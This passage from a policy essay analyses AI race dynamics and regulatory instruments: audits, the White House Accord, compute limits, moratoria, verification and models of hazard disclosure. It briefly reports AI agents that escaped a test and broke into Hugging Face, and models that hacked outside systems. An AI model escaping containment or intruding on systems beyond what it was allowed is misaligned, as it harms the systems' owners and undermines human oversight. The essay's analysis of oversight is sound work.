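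An auditor who knows more than the developer can teach it something. Suppose a fault in a common training method has a 10% chance each year of causing a visible incident at any one company. A company that sees only its own records has a 10% chance of learning about the fault that year, while an auditor who works with five companies has a 41% chance. The auditor would need permission to pass on the warning, and confidentiality agreements might forbid it.

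Audits are also limited by what they check. ARI argues that state laws requiring companies to publish frameworks do not guarantee that those frameworks are adequate. A company that promised very little in its framework could pass every compliance audit by keeping that promise.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiators might not even introduce a bill before the November elections. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a separate AI safety bill of Warner's (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Six companies then made a voluntary commitment at the White House.

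The White House Accord on Super Intelligence carries the signatures of President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that they help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or break into systems themselves.
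- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation and notes that Amodei called it only "a start". Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

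The board committee could reduce ignorance at the top of a company. Basu mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors would be less likely to miss such warnings if an independent auditor reported them. Whether they acted would still depend on how much a delay would cost the company.

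Gan argues that the accord would not slow the race, because it leaves every company free to choose its speed and to gain from being ahead. Audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more safety research. The table uses the earlier model of three racing companies to compare a generous estimate of that effect with the effect of limits on speed.

| Change | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
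|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Every company raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power | 75% | 54% |
| One company limits capability research to 0.06% | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| A rule limits all three to 10% | 10% | 52% |
| A rule limits all three to 5% | 5% | 40% |
| A rule limits all three to 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% |

Extra safety research helps, but companies respond by racing as fast as their remaining computing power allows. Extreme restraint by one company achieves only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every company. A voluntary promise by all three companies to keep to 0.06% wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again. These numbers depend on the model's uncertain estimates of danger. Gan also doesn't model how well the accord's auditors and committees would work, though the argument about speed doesn't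 depend on that.

### A binding limit on speed

The AI Futures Project suggests slowing AI development by restricting how companies use their computing power. The government might require each company to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that some of the safety research would also improve capabilities, as much as another 5% of computing power would. In Gan's model, limiting every company to 5% cuts the risk to 40%, and limiting them all to 10% cuts it to 52%, without counting the benefit of more safety research.

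This rule changes incentives directly, because a company no longer has to fear that restraint will let its rivals get ahead. It also requires less judgement from the regulator than estimating existential risk would, since inspectors can measure computing power. Inspectors would still have to watch for evasion, because a company could label its capability work as safety research or use customers' requests to generate training data. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes making companies publish most of their safety research and banning them from training on customers' data.

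Companies that agreed on such a limit among themselves might break competition law. Gan notes that lawyers have raised this concern even about the accord's regular meetings. A government rule would avoid this problem. OpenAI also argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single company should decide the pace of AI. But its proposals include a federal version of recent and pending state laws, as Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and the state laws in force set no limit on speed.

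### When would states agree to pause?

A national limit leaves foreign companies free to continue. The AI Futures Project thinks an American slowdown would slow China too, because the models Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced. If that is not enough, governments would have to agree to slow down.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, four quantities determine whether each of two states races or pauses: how far one state is ahead, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain the technology is. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe lowers both states' payoffs by C. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing carries no such risk but makes a state less likely to win.

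The threshold of 1.6 given earlier implies that a racing state has about an 82% chance of beating an equally capable one that pauses. If both pause and losing is worth nothing, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

which is less than 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the same reasoning would lower the threshold to about 0.8, so a less decisive victory makes a pause easier to keep. Greater uncertainty about the technology helps as well, because a sprint is then less likely to settle who wins.

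Roussel and colleagues call the range below this threshold "Preemption", the range between it and the second threshold of 8.9 "Trust", and the range above 8.9 "Safe Harmony". They call the case in which only the leader pauses "Subversion".

States act on what they believe the cost C to be. If C is really 5 and both governments think it is 1, they will race, even though a pause would be stable if they knew the truth. A moratorium may therefore depend on correcting governments' ignorance before diplomats can do much about their incentives. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the model for general readers by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still expect racing to be worth the risk. The model also favors pauses, since none of its four quantities measures what people lose by waiting for AI's benefits.

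### What verification adds

Verification serves a different purpose in each kind of race. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer got 2.5 if both held back, 3 if it secretly raced and 0.1 if both raced. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a secret racer at the start, and the rival then races too. The expected payoff from cheating is 3(1 − d) + 0.1d, which is less than 2.5 once d is above about 17%. Fairly weak inspections would therefore deter cheating if they came early. The prospect of being caught would not deter a developer if its rival would by then be too far behind to respond.

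In an assurance game, neither side wants to cheat if the other is holding back, so verification mainly helps by making each side more confident that the other is doing so. When one racer created a 3% risk and two created 3.6%, each side had to be 79% sure that the other would hold back before it would do the same. A state might be only 60% sure before inspections that would catch 80% of violations and raise no false alarms. If the inspectors find nothing, its confidence should rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88%, which is enough for it to hold back.

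Governments have to develop ways to verify a slowdown before they need them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Inspectors who confirm that a rival has slowed down reduce one side's ignorance about the other, but they don't show whether the agreed speed is safe.

### The instruments compared

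The table covers the instruments discussed so far. For those that work on both problems, the last column gives the weakness that is hardest to remove.

| Instrument | What it changes directly | Whose incentive or ignorance | What it presupposes | How it fails if the other diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on realised harm; strict liability | The developer's share of the harm | Developer's incentive | Courts or officials can trace the harm, and the developer can pay | An optimistic developer expects to pay little |
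| Tax on expected harm | The price of a release | Developer's incentive, set by the regulator's estimate | The regulator knows the risk | A regulator that is ignorant too sets the wrong price |
| Taxes on profits, stock or electricity | The company's costs | Hardly any incentive to take care | The government spends the money on safety | Ignorance remains unless the money pays for research |
| Negligence | Whether a careless developer pays | Developer's incentive, set by the court's view of care | The court knows which precautions work | If nobody knows a good precaution, the court cannot require one |
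| Damages for near misses | The cost of small accidents | Developer's incentive | Warning shots happen, and juries can estimate what might have followed | A developer that expects no accidents ignores the threat |
| Compulsory insurance | The price of risk before release | Developer's incentive, set by the insurer's estimate | Insurers have data and can cover large losses | Insurers that don't know the risk misprice it or refuse cover |
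| Evaluations | Knowledge of what a model can do and tends to do | Ignorance of developers, buyers and regulators | The model behaves in use as it does in tests | A developer that bears little harm releases anyway |
| Forecasting | Estimates of future systems and their effects | Everyone's ignorance | The forecasts are accurate | Companies that gain from racing keep racing |
| Interpretability | Knowledge of why a model behaves as it does | Mainly the developer's ignorance | Access to the model, and methods that work | The developer won't pay to act on what it finds |
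| Capped trial, then approval | How many people a system can reach before there is evidence | Developer's incentive; everyone's ignorance | The regulator is right about the risk and can reverse a release | A developer may hide bad results |
| Licensing | The right to train or sell | Developer's incentive; ignorance of developer and regulator | The regulator can judge the evidence | Nobody tests for a danger that nobody has thought of |
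| Disclosure and audit laws | What outsiders know | Outsiders' ignorance; developer's incentive if they react | Outsiders care and can respond | A developer unaware of a danger cannot disclose it |
| White House Accord | Checks inside each company | Ignorance of executives and directors | Companies keep their promises | Each company still gains from speed |
| Binding limit on speed | What a company can gain by racing | Developers' incentives | Inspectors can detect evasion | Rule-makers who underestimate the danger set the limit too high |
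| Moratorium between states | Whether governments let companies race | States' incentives and their distrust of each other | Verification, and no way for a lagging state to overtake in secret | Governments that see little danger don't join |

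## Should developers publish what they learn about danger?

A company that finds out its AI system is dangerous can warn people who can guard against the danger, but its rivals will hear the warning too and may conclude that the company is ahead of them. If the main problem is ignorance, the company should publish, because fewer people will then misjudge the risk. It should be more careful if the main problem is bad incentives, because a rival that thinks it is falling behind has a stronger reason to hurry.

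### What a rival can infer from a warning

Ding, a researcher at Renmin University of China, has modelled this conflict. A laboratory tests its system and sometimes finds evidence of a dangerous capability that outsiders can verify. The laboratory knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage, but outsiders don't. It can publish a warning, which takes resources to prepare, or stay silent.

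If a laboratory publishes what it learns about a danger, defenders respond, for example by patching vulnerable software, which makes an accident less likely. A rival laboratory then decides whether to keep to its schedule or bring forward its next big investment. Investing sooner makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both laboratories.

The warning proves only that the hazard exists. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the rival can also treat it as a clue to the sender's progress. Speeding up is worth v_H to the rival if the sender is advanced and v_L if it isn't. The first value is larger, because moving early matters most when a competitor has a lead that the rival can still overtake. Speeding up always costs c, and a confirmed hazard adds a further cost h because rushing is then more dangerous. The rival therefore speeds up only if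 it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is at least

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

Let q be the share of hazard findings that come from advanced laboratories. Warnings sometimes cause the rival to speed up, which Ding calls pursuit, if and only if q > u. This condition means that a typical hazard finding is strong enough evidence of progress to outweigh the expense and danger of rushing.

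In Ding's numerical example, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3, so u is 60%. Advanced laboratories produce 70% of hazard findings, which is above u, so some warnings cause pursuit. Pursuit costs an advanced laboratory 3, because it has a valuable lead to lose, and any other laboratory 1. Suppose a warning is worth 4 to the sender before preparation costs, which range from 0 to 12.

If the rival never sped up after a warning, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. Then 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would do better to speed up. If it always sped up after a warning, many advanced laboratories would stay silent. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would do better not to speed up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 18% of the hazards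 they find and the others publish 28%, although both have equally good evidence.

### Paying laboratories to warn

A government that wanted more warnings might reward developers for sending them. In the example, the sender gets a benefit of 4, of which 0.75 comes from making an accident less likely and 3.25 from an outside reward, such as a subsidy. The table shows the results for other reward levels.

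| Outside reward | Advanced laboratories that publish a hazard | Other laboratories that publish a hazard | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

The changes in risk are small because they are averages over all projects, most of which have no hazard to report. Ding chose the numbers only to illustrate the model. A larger reward produces more warnings, but it also makes pursuit more likely after each one. Defenders who act on a warning reduce the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while pursuit raises it by 4. Warnings therefore do more harm than good when pursuit follows more than three quarters of them.

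An official checking whether the subsidy worked could easily miss this, because the warnings remain accurate and come from the same mix of senders while the race gets faster. In each of the first three rows, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories. A higher reward persuades more of those laboratories to publish, but the rival responds by speeding up more often, which deters just enough of them from publishing to keep the share at 60%.

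In this model, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely when the sender gets no outside reward. The warning itself and any pursuit that follows are both losses to the sender, and its only gain is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. It therefore sends a warning only if the defenders' response reduces the risk by more than the rival's haste increases it.

That is reassuring about the warnings laboratories choose to give, but in the first row they publish very few. Each laboratory considers only its own small share of the harm from an accident, so it warns too rarely, and a modest subsidy helps. Ding also finds a second possible outcome at very low rewards, in which no laboratory warns because they all expect a rival to treat any warning as a sign of great progress. Ding considers this outcome fragile because a laboratory that wasn't advanced would gain the most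 from warning.

The guarantee depends on the sender caring about the same accident that pursuit makes more likely. It could fail if a warning protected the sender's customers while the rival's haste endangered strangers. It could also fail if the sender wanted publicity or lenient treatment from regulators, which work like a subsidy.

### Is it safer not to know who is ahead?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of AI races, suggests that rivals should know as little as possible about each other. In the model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

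Suppose two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that discover they are almost level cut precautions, because a small cut could decide who wins. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and then it will win only if the other team is weaker still.

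Openness can lower the risk even in this model. If the teams minded losing half as much, and capabilities ranged only from 0 to 0.5, the risk would be 67% when both teams knew both capabilities and 78% when each knew only its own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. If one state leads by d, its chance of winning is

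1 / (1 + e^(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50. Sharing information has two opposite effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close take fewer precautions. In the researchers' main numerical case, it is more dangerous for both states to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. The result of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which any lead, however small, decides the race.

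Shulman thought that small leads matter a great deal in AI, while Askell and colleagues were less sure.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials couldn't check this and believed they were far behind, so they built missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned the truth, when the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. That race might have been slower if the facts had been public. But the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik was public, and it led the Americans to hurry their own delayed satellite programme because it showed they were only slightly behind. The boast and the launch happened in the same month, so it is hard to tell how much of the American reaction came from each. The cases show that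 both effects are plausible, but not which is more common.

Secrecy has another drawback that these models leave out, because nobody in them can agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that can hide new models for a time may keep racing no matter how high the hazard is. A rival that cannot see what others are doing may also assume the worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

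### News about danger and news about capability

How much rivals can infer about a developer's progress from its warning depends on the kind of danger. If hazards were equally common in advanced and less advanced projects, a rival would learn only that rushing is riskier than it had thought, and in Ding's model there would be no pursuit. A fault in a training method that every company uses is close to this case, as is a monitoring tool that fails to detect sabotage. Companies can publish such findings with little fear of speeding up a race. A model that can break into most of the world's computers is at the other extreme, because the danger is itself an impressive capability.

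Pursuit also depends on how seriously the rival takes the danger. In the numerical example, the confirmed hazard added a cost of 3 to speeding up. If the evidence convinced the rival that the cost was 5, it would speed up only if it thought the sender was at least 80% likely to be advanced. Only 70% of hazard findings come from advanced laboratories, so no warning would cause pursuit. If the rival gave the evidence little weight and put the cost at only 1, it would speed up after every warning at a reward of 3.25, and publishing would make an accident more likely. A warning is therefore safest to publish when it convinces the rival of the danger without revealing whether the sender is ahead. Liability that made the rival bear more of the harm would also discourage pursuit.

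Companies sometimes react quickly to news about capability. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a special effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. But the rumours did not mention any danger, so OpenAI had no new reason for caution to weigh against its wish to catch up.

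### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company did not plan a general release. Instead, it gave access to a group of large technology, security and financial companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that hides the details but lets anyone check them once they are public.

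Rivals learned more from the announcement than they would from a warning in Ding's model, because Anthropic also published its AI model's scores on coding and cybersecurity tests. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If he was right that the warning attracted customers, Anthropic had an outside reward for giving it, and Ding's guarantee about voluntary warnings would not apply.

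A week later, OpenAI expanded a programme, begun in February, that gives security professionals special access to its models. The expansion may have been purely defensive. Ding concludes that we can't tell from public records whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

The evidence about defenders is better but also ambiguous. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. We would expect such a rise if defenders had responded. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, learned of only one minor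 flaw from the model.

Access to the model probably also mattered more than the announcement. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard about it. The case therefore doesn't show that the public warning made anyone safer or led anyone to race.

### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI revealed much less about a danger they found later in the year. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the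 public.

Publishing methods could help attackers. Exact dates would be less useful to them, but could help a rival work out how fast the companies' models were improving. The companies did not say whether this was one of their reasons.

On December 2 the National Security Agency publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, new codes designed to withstand quantum computers, and cited private disclosures from AI companies. The warning had to be public because every organisation that uses the weak codes has to replace them. The new codes rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, so people could learn what to do without learning how to mount an attack.

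The missing details caused alarm and confusion. Neither the companies nor the government had said which codes were affected, or whether the attacks broke them or only weakened them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people online filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Anthropic had added to the confusion by publishing a different, impractical attack on some of the post-quantum codes two days before the agency's announcement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

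These events can't show whether holding back the details prevented an attack or slowed a rival, since nobody knows what would have happened if the companies had published everything or nothing. Two companies made similar discoveries within months, which suggests that a third could do so without help. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", so defenders have to move quickly to use any head start that secrecy gives them.

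### Reporting in confidence

Laboratories could instead send their evidence to defenders or the government without telling rivals. Ding cites a 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues for institutions that would coordinate such reports. Ding also examines letting laboratories choose between a confidential report and a public warning. In the example with an outside reward of 3.25, suppose both options earn the same reward, but a confidential report reaches fewer defenders and so reduces the risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3. The share of public warnings that lead to pursuit then falls from 61% to 8%, and the average reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

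Most of this improvement comes from laboratories that still warn publicly. A public warning is worth 0.25 more to the sender than a confidential report, while pursuit by a rival lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3. If pursuit followed more than about 8% of public warnings (0.25 / 3), every advanced laboratory would report in confidence. The rival would then know that public warnings came only from less advanced laboratories, and would have no reason to speed up. The option to report in confidence therefore protects the advanced laboratories that still warn publicly, because it keeps pursuit at or below that rate. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so in confidence.

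The confidential option helps much less without the reward. By the same formulas, risk would fall by only 0.024 percentage points instead of 0.020, because few laboratories would report anything. The option is useful mainly because it lets a government pay for warnings without speeding up the race.

A government could also make reporting compulsory. If laboratories had to publish every hazard they found, 70% of the warnings would come from advanced laboratories, the rival would speed up after every warning, and the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If they had to report every hazard confidentially and nothing leaked, the chance would fall by 0.4 points. Both estimates assume that laboratories would keep looking for hazards, although a duty to disclose can discourage testing. The difference between them also shows a weakness of disclosure laws that treat all safety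 information alike, since rivals learn much less from a published safety framework than from a report of a dangerous new capability.

Leaks would reduce the benefit of compulsory confidential reporting, and in this example reporting would increase the risk if word reached the rival more than half the time. Real defenders may also be rivals. Google was one of the first partners in Project Glasswing, and it competes with Anthropic to build the most advanced models. Anthropic could hardly have left Google out, because it makes Android and Chrome. If a report goes to a government, intelligence agencies may want to use a weakness before anyone fixes it, and officials may respond to news of a dangerous capability by trying to get ahead of other countries.

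Confidential reports also do little to correct a developer's incentives, because customers and courts never see them. Outside researchers can't check the evidence either. A time limit on the secrecy would make some of these problems temporary. Anthropic promised to reveal the details of vulnerabilities once they were fixed and to report publicly on the project within 90 days. A 90-day deadline suits software that its makers can patch in weeks, but it would be too short for the cryptography findings. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to replace the weak codes in their own systems, and many other organisations will probably take longer.

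Someone has to see companies' unpublished findings to learn whether they are hiding dangers for fear of their rivals. Ding therefore recommends that an oversight body or an independent evaluator keep compulsory, confidential records of companies' tests and compare them with the public warnings. If advanced companies published a smaller share of their alarming results than other companies did, that would be evidence that they were keeping quiet for fear of pursuit by rivals.

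## Do the diagnoses disagree about early release and the number of developers?

A company that shares its test results can share only what its tests found. Millions of users will find more, including faults and harmful uses that nobody thought to test for. This is a reason to release AI systems early, while they are still weak, if ignorance is the main problem. But if bad incentives are the main problem, companies need no encouragement to release early, because competition already pushes them to release too soon.

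The diagnoses also seem to conflict over how many developers there should be. Fewer developers would weaken the race but also leave fewer independent judgements about what is safe.

### Many tries

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company favours early release. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which developers could prepare for only by treating existing systems as more dangerous than they seemed. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system", an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Ten years* adds that early versions give people time to form intuitions, so that "society and the technology can co-evolve".

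In *Our principles*, Altman calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but says it led OpenAI to this strategy. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, disputes the contrast between the old approach and the new one. He replied that OpenAI had also released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, a developer can be cautious and still learn from release, as long as each step is small.

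Barnett made a similar argument in another comment under Barnes's post. The full Founders Pledge report says developers must align a powerful AI system on the first try. Barnett replied that the first general systems would be too weak to overpower humanity, so "we will likely have many tries", each giving evidence about the next. The Hugging Face break-in fits his description, since it was a serious failure that people survived and studied. But OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, so nobody had to release anything to learn from the break-in.

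In the same comment, Barnett accepted that people probably couldn't undo the wide deployment of AI, any more than they could undo electricity or the internet. He thought this was true of nearly all technologies, so it was no special reason for caution. But irreversibility weakens the case for many tries, because a lesson is less useful if people can no longer act on it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, rejects early release for superintelligence. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if there is a decent chance of extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it. Nobody can learn from a deployment that kills everyone. The response also objects that OpenAI treats the evidence companies gather as the only kind that matters. That objection is a little unfair, because OpenAI wrote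 that it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves room for theory.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back. Society learns just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

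In their illustration, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add the others as confidence grows. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

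If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage. With future losses discounted at 4% a year, damage that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about 71 at the lower growth rate and 500 at the higher one. A delay also sacrifices less, because the later gains are so large. The result depends on the damage being large. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

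Private companies adopt too quickly in this model because they count only part of the damage. In one version they count its square root, so a company facing damages of 4 behaves as society would if the damages were 2. The incentive diagnosis and the value of learning are therefore both reasons to delay.

But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn just as fast if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only through use. He thinks lab tests work well for many physical products but may miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour. For example, a social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people treat one another over several years.

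If people learn about a technology by using it and can reverse adoption, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster. If they can't reverse it, those who expected the technology to be worthwhile should start more slowly than they otherwise would, while those who expected it to be slightly harmful may have a reason to try it on a limited scale.

### A release in two periods

A simple version of Gans's model shows how much reversibility matters. Suppose a system earns 1 unit in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 4 units of damage in each period of use. A full release in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful. There is no discounting, and never releasing the system is worth 0.

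| Part of the expected value to society | Harmful system comes off the market | Harmful system stays in use |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Second period, if the system is safe | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Second period, if it is harmful | 0 | 0.3 × (1 − 4) = −0.9 |
| Total | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Releasing the system causes a loss of 0.2 in the first period, whether or not it can be withdrawn later. If it can be withdrawn, society should release it, because the information gained is worth more than the loss. If it can't, society should hold it back, because the information comes too late to use. If withdrawal might fail, release is worthwhile as long as the chance that withdrawal succeeds is above about 44%.

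Better tests strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose the developer can spend the first period testing the system instead of releasing it, and then release it only if the test finds nothing wrong. If the developer can withdraw a system after release, waiting is better than releasing at once when the test catches more than about 78% of harmful systems. If withdrawal is impossible, releasing later is better than never releasing when the test catches at least 23% of them.

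A partial release can be the best choice even when it is permanent. In Gans's model, a release to half the market has a 50% chance of revealing a harmful system. If the risk is 20%, society should begin with about two thirds of the market, although it would release the system to everyone if it could learn nothing from use. If the risk is 26%, it should begin with almost half, although without learning it would release nothing. At 30%, even the best partial release loses too much to be worthwhile.

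The developer's incentives and beliefs do not appear in the table, but they affect which column applies. A developer that bears only 10% of the damage counts 0.4 in damage each period, less than the 1 it earns. It would keep selling the system after learning that it was harmful, so society would get −0.4 even though withdrawal was technically easy. The developer would withdraw the system voluntarily only if it bore more than a quarter of the damage. An ignorant developer that bore all of the damage would stop once it saw the harm. If it thought the risk was 10%, it would be too eager to release the system, but release would still be the right decision because the system could be withdrawn.

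Under either diagnosis, society should allow a release if somebody can and will withdraw the system if it proves harmful, and block the release if nobody can. The decision therefore depends more on whether the release can be reversed than on the diagnosis, but who should have the power to withdraw the system does depend on the diagnosis. A well-informed regulator needs that power if the developer has bad incentives, while a developer that was merely ignorant could keep it.

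A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded or undo an attack that someone has carried out with a model's help. Even a system that is easy to switch off may do too much harm first. If the damage in the example were above about 5.7 in each period, instead of 4, releasing the system in order to learn from the release would be a mistake even if withdrawal were certain. OpenAI's argument is therefore much stronger for a chatbot that gives bad advice than for a system that might help start an epidemic.

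### Too early or too late

Competition can lead companies to release too early or too late. In the model by Choi and colleagues, each of two companies either releases its AI system in the first period or tests it privately and decides in the second whether to release it. A company that releases early keeps more than half the market if its system is safe, while one that waits can see whether its rival's system failed, which tells it something about its own system if the two share faults.

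The table applies their formulas to two systems that are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 57% chance that both are unsafe. A company with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe system. An unsafe system costs it 1 in liability, and the company then withdraws it. If both companies enter the market at the start, they split the gains and costs equally.

| Choices | Tests find every fault; early company keeps 90% of the market | Tests find 80% of faults; early company keeps 55% |
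|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.145 each | 0.145 each |
| Both wait | 0.215 each | 0.112 each |
| One releases early | Early: 0.247; other: 0.043 | Early: 0.097; other: 0.194 |

In the middle column, each company does better by releasing early whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. They learn nothing from early release, because the tests would have found any fault. In the last column, being first is worth little and the tests miss some faults. Each company therefore waits, hoping its rival will release first and reveal those faults, although both would gain if both released.

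"Too late" here means later than would maximize the companies' joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would do enough damage to the public, and the second period does not matter much more than the first, it is better for society that both companies wait. The free-riding in the last column would then protect the public by accident. Free-riding is a more serious problem for ordinary faults, which people need to discover and can discover without too much harm.

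The researchers also work out how much liability would lead a single company to release at the best time for society. The company's share of the harm should equal its share of the benefit. If customers receive three quarters of the benefit, for example, the company should pay for a quarter of the harm. Full liability would make it release too late, because it would weigh all the harm against only part of the benefit. With two companies, this rule aligns their joint interest with society's, but each may still rush to release first.

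A regulator may not know how developers learn or what they want. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this problem with a single company that learns both by using a technology and by waiting. Its solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and makes that the company's maximum speed. It raises the limit as reassuring evidence arrives.

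They prove that no other policy gives society a better guarantee in the worst case. A company that cares less than society about the harm would normally go as fast as the limit allowed. If it goes slower, it must see some value in waiting for more evidence, and society also gains from the delay. The proof assumes that the company begins with the same beliefs as the regulator and learns at least as much. It doesn't cover a developer that is merely too optimistic, but such a developer would presumably go as fast as the limit allowed, which is the speed the regulator wanted. The limit can't help if the regulator is also too optimistic, or if companies are waiting for one another.

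### Fewer developers or more approaches?

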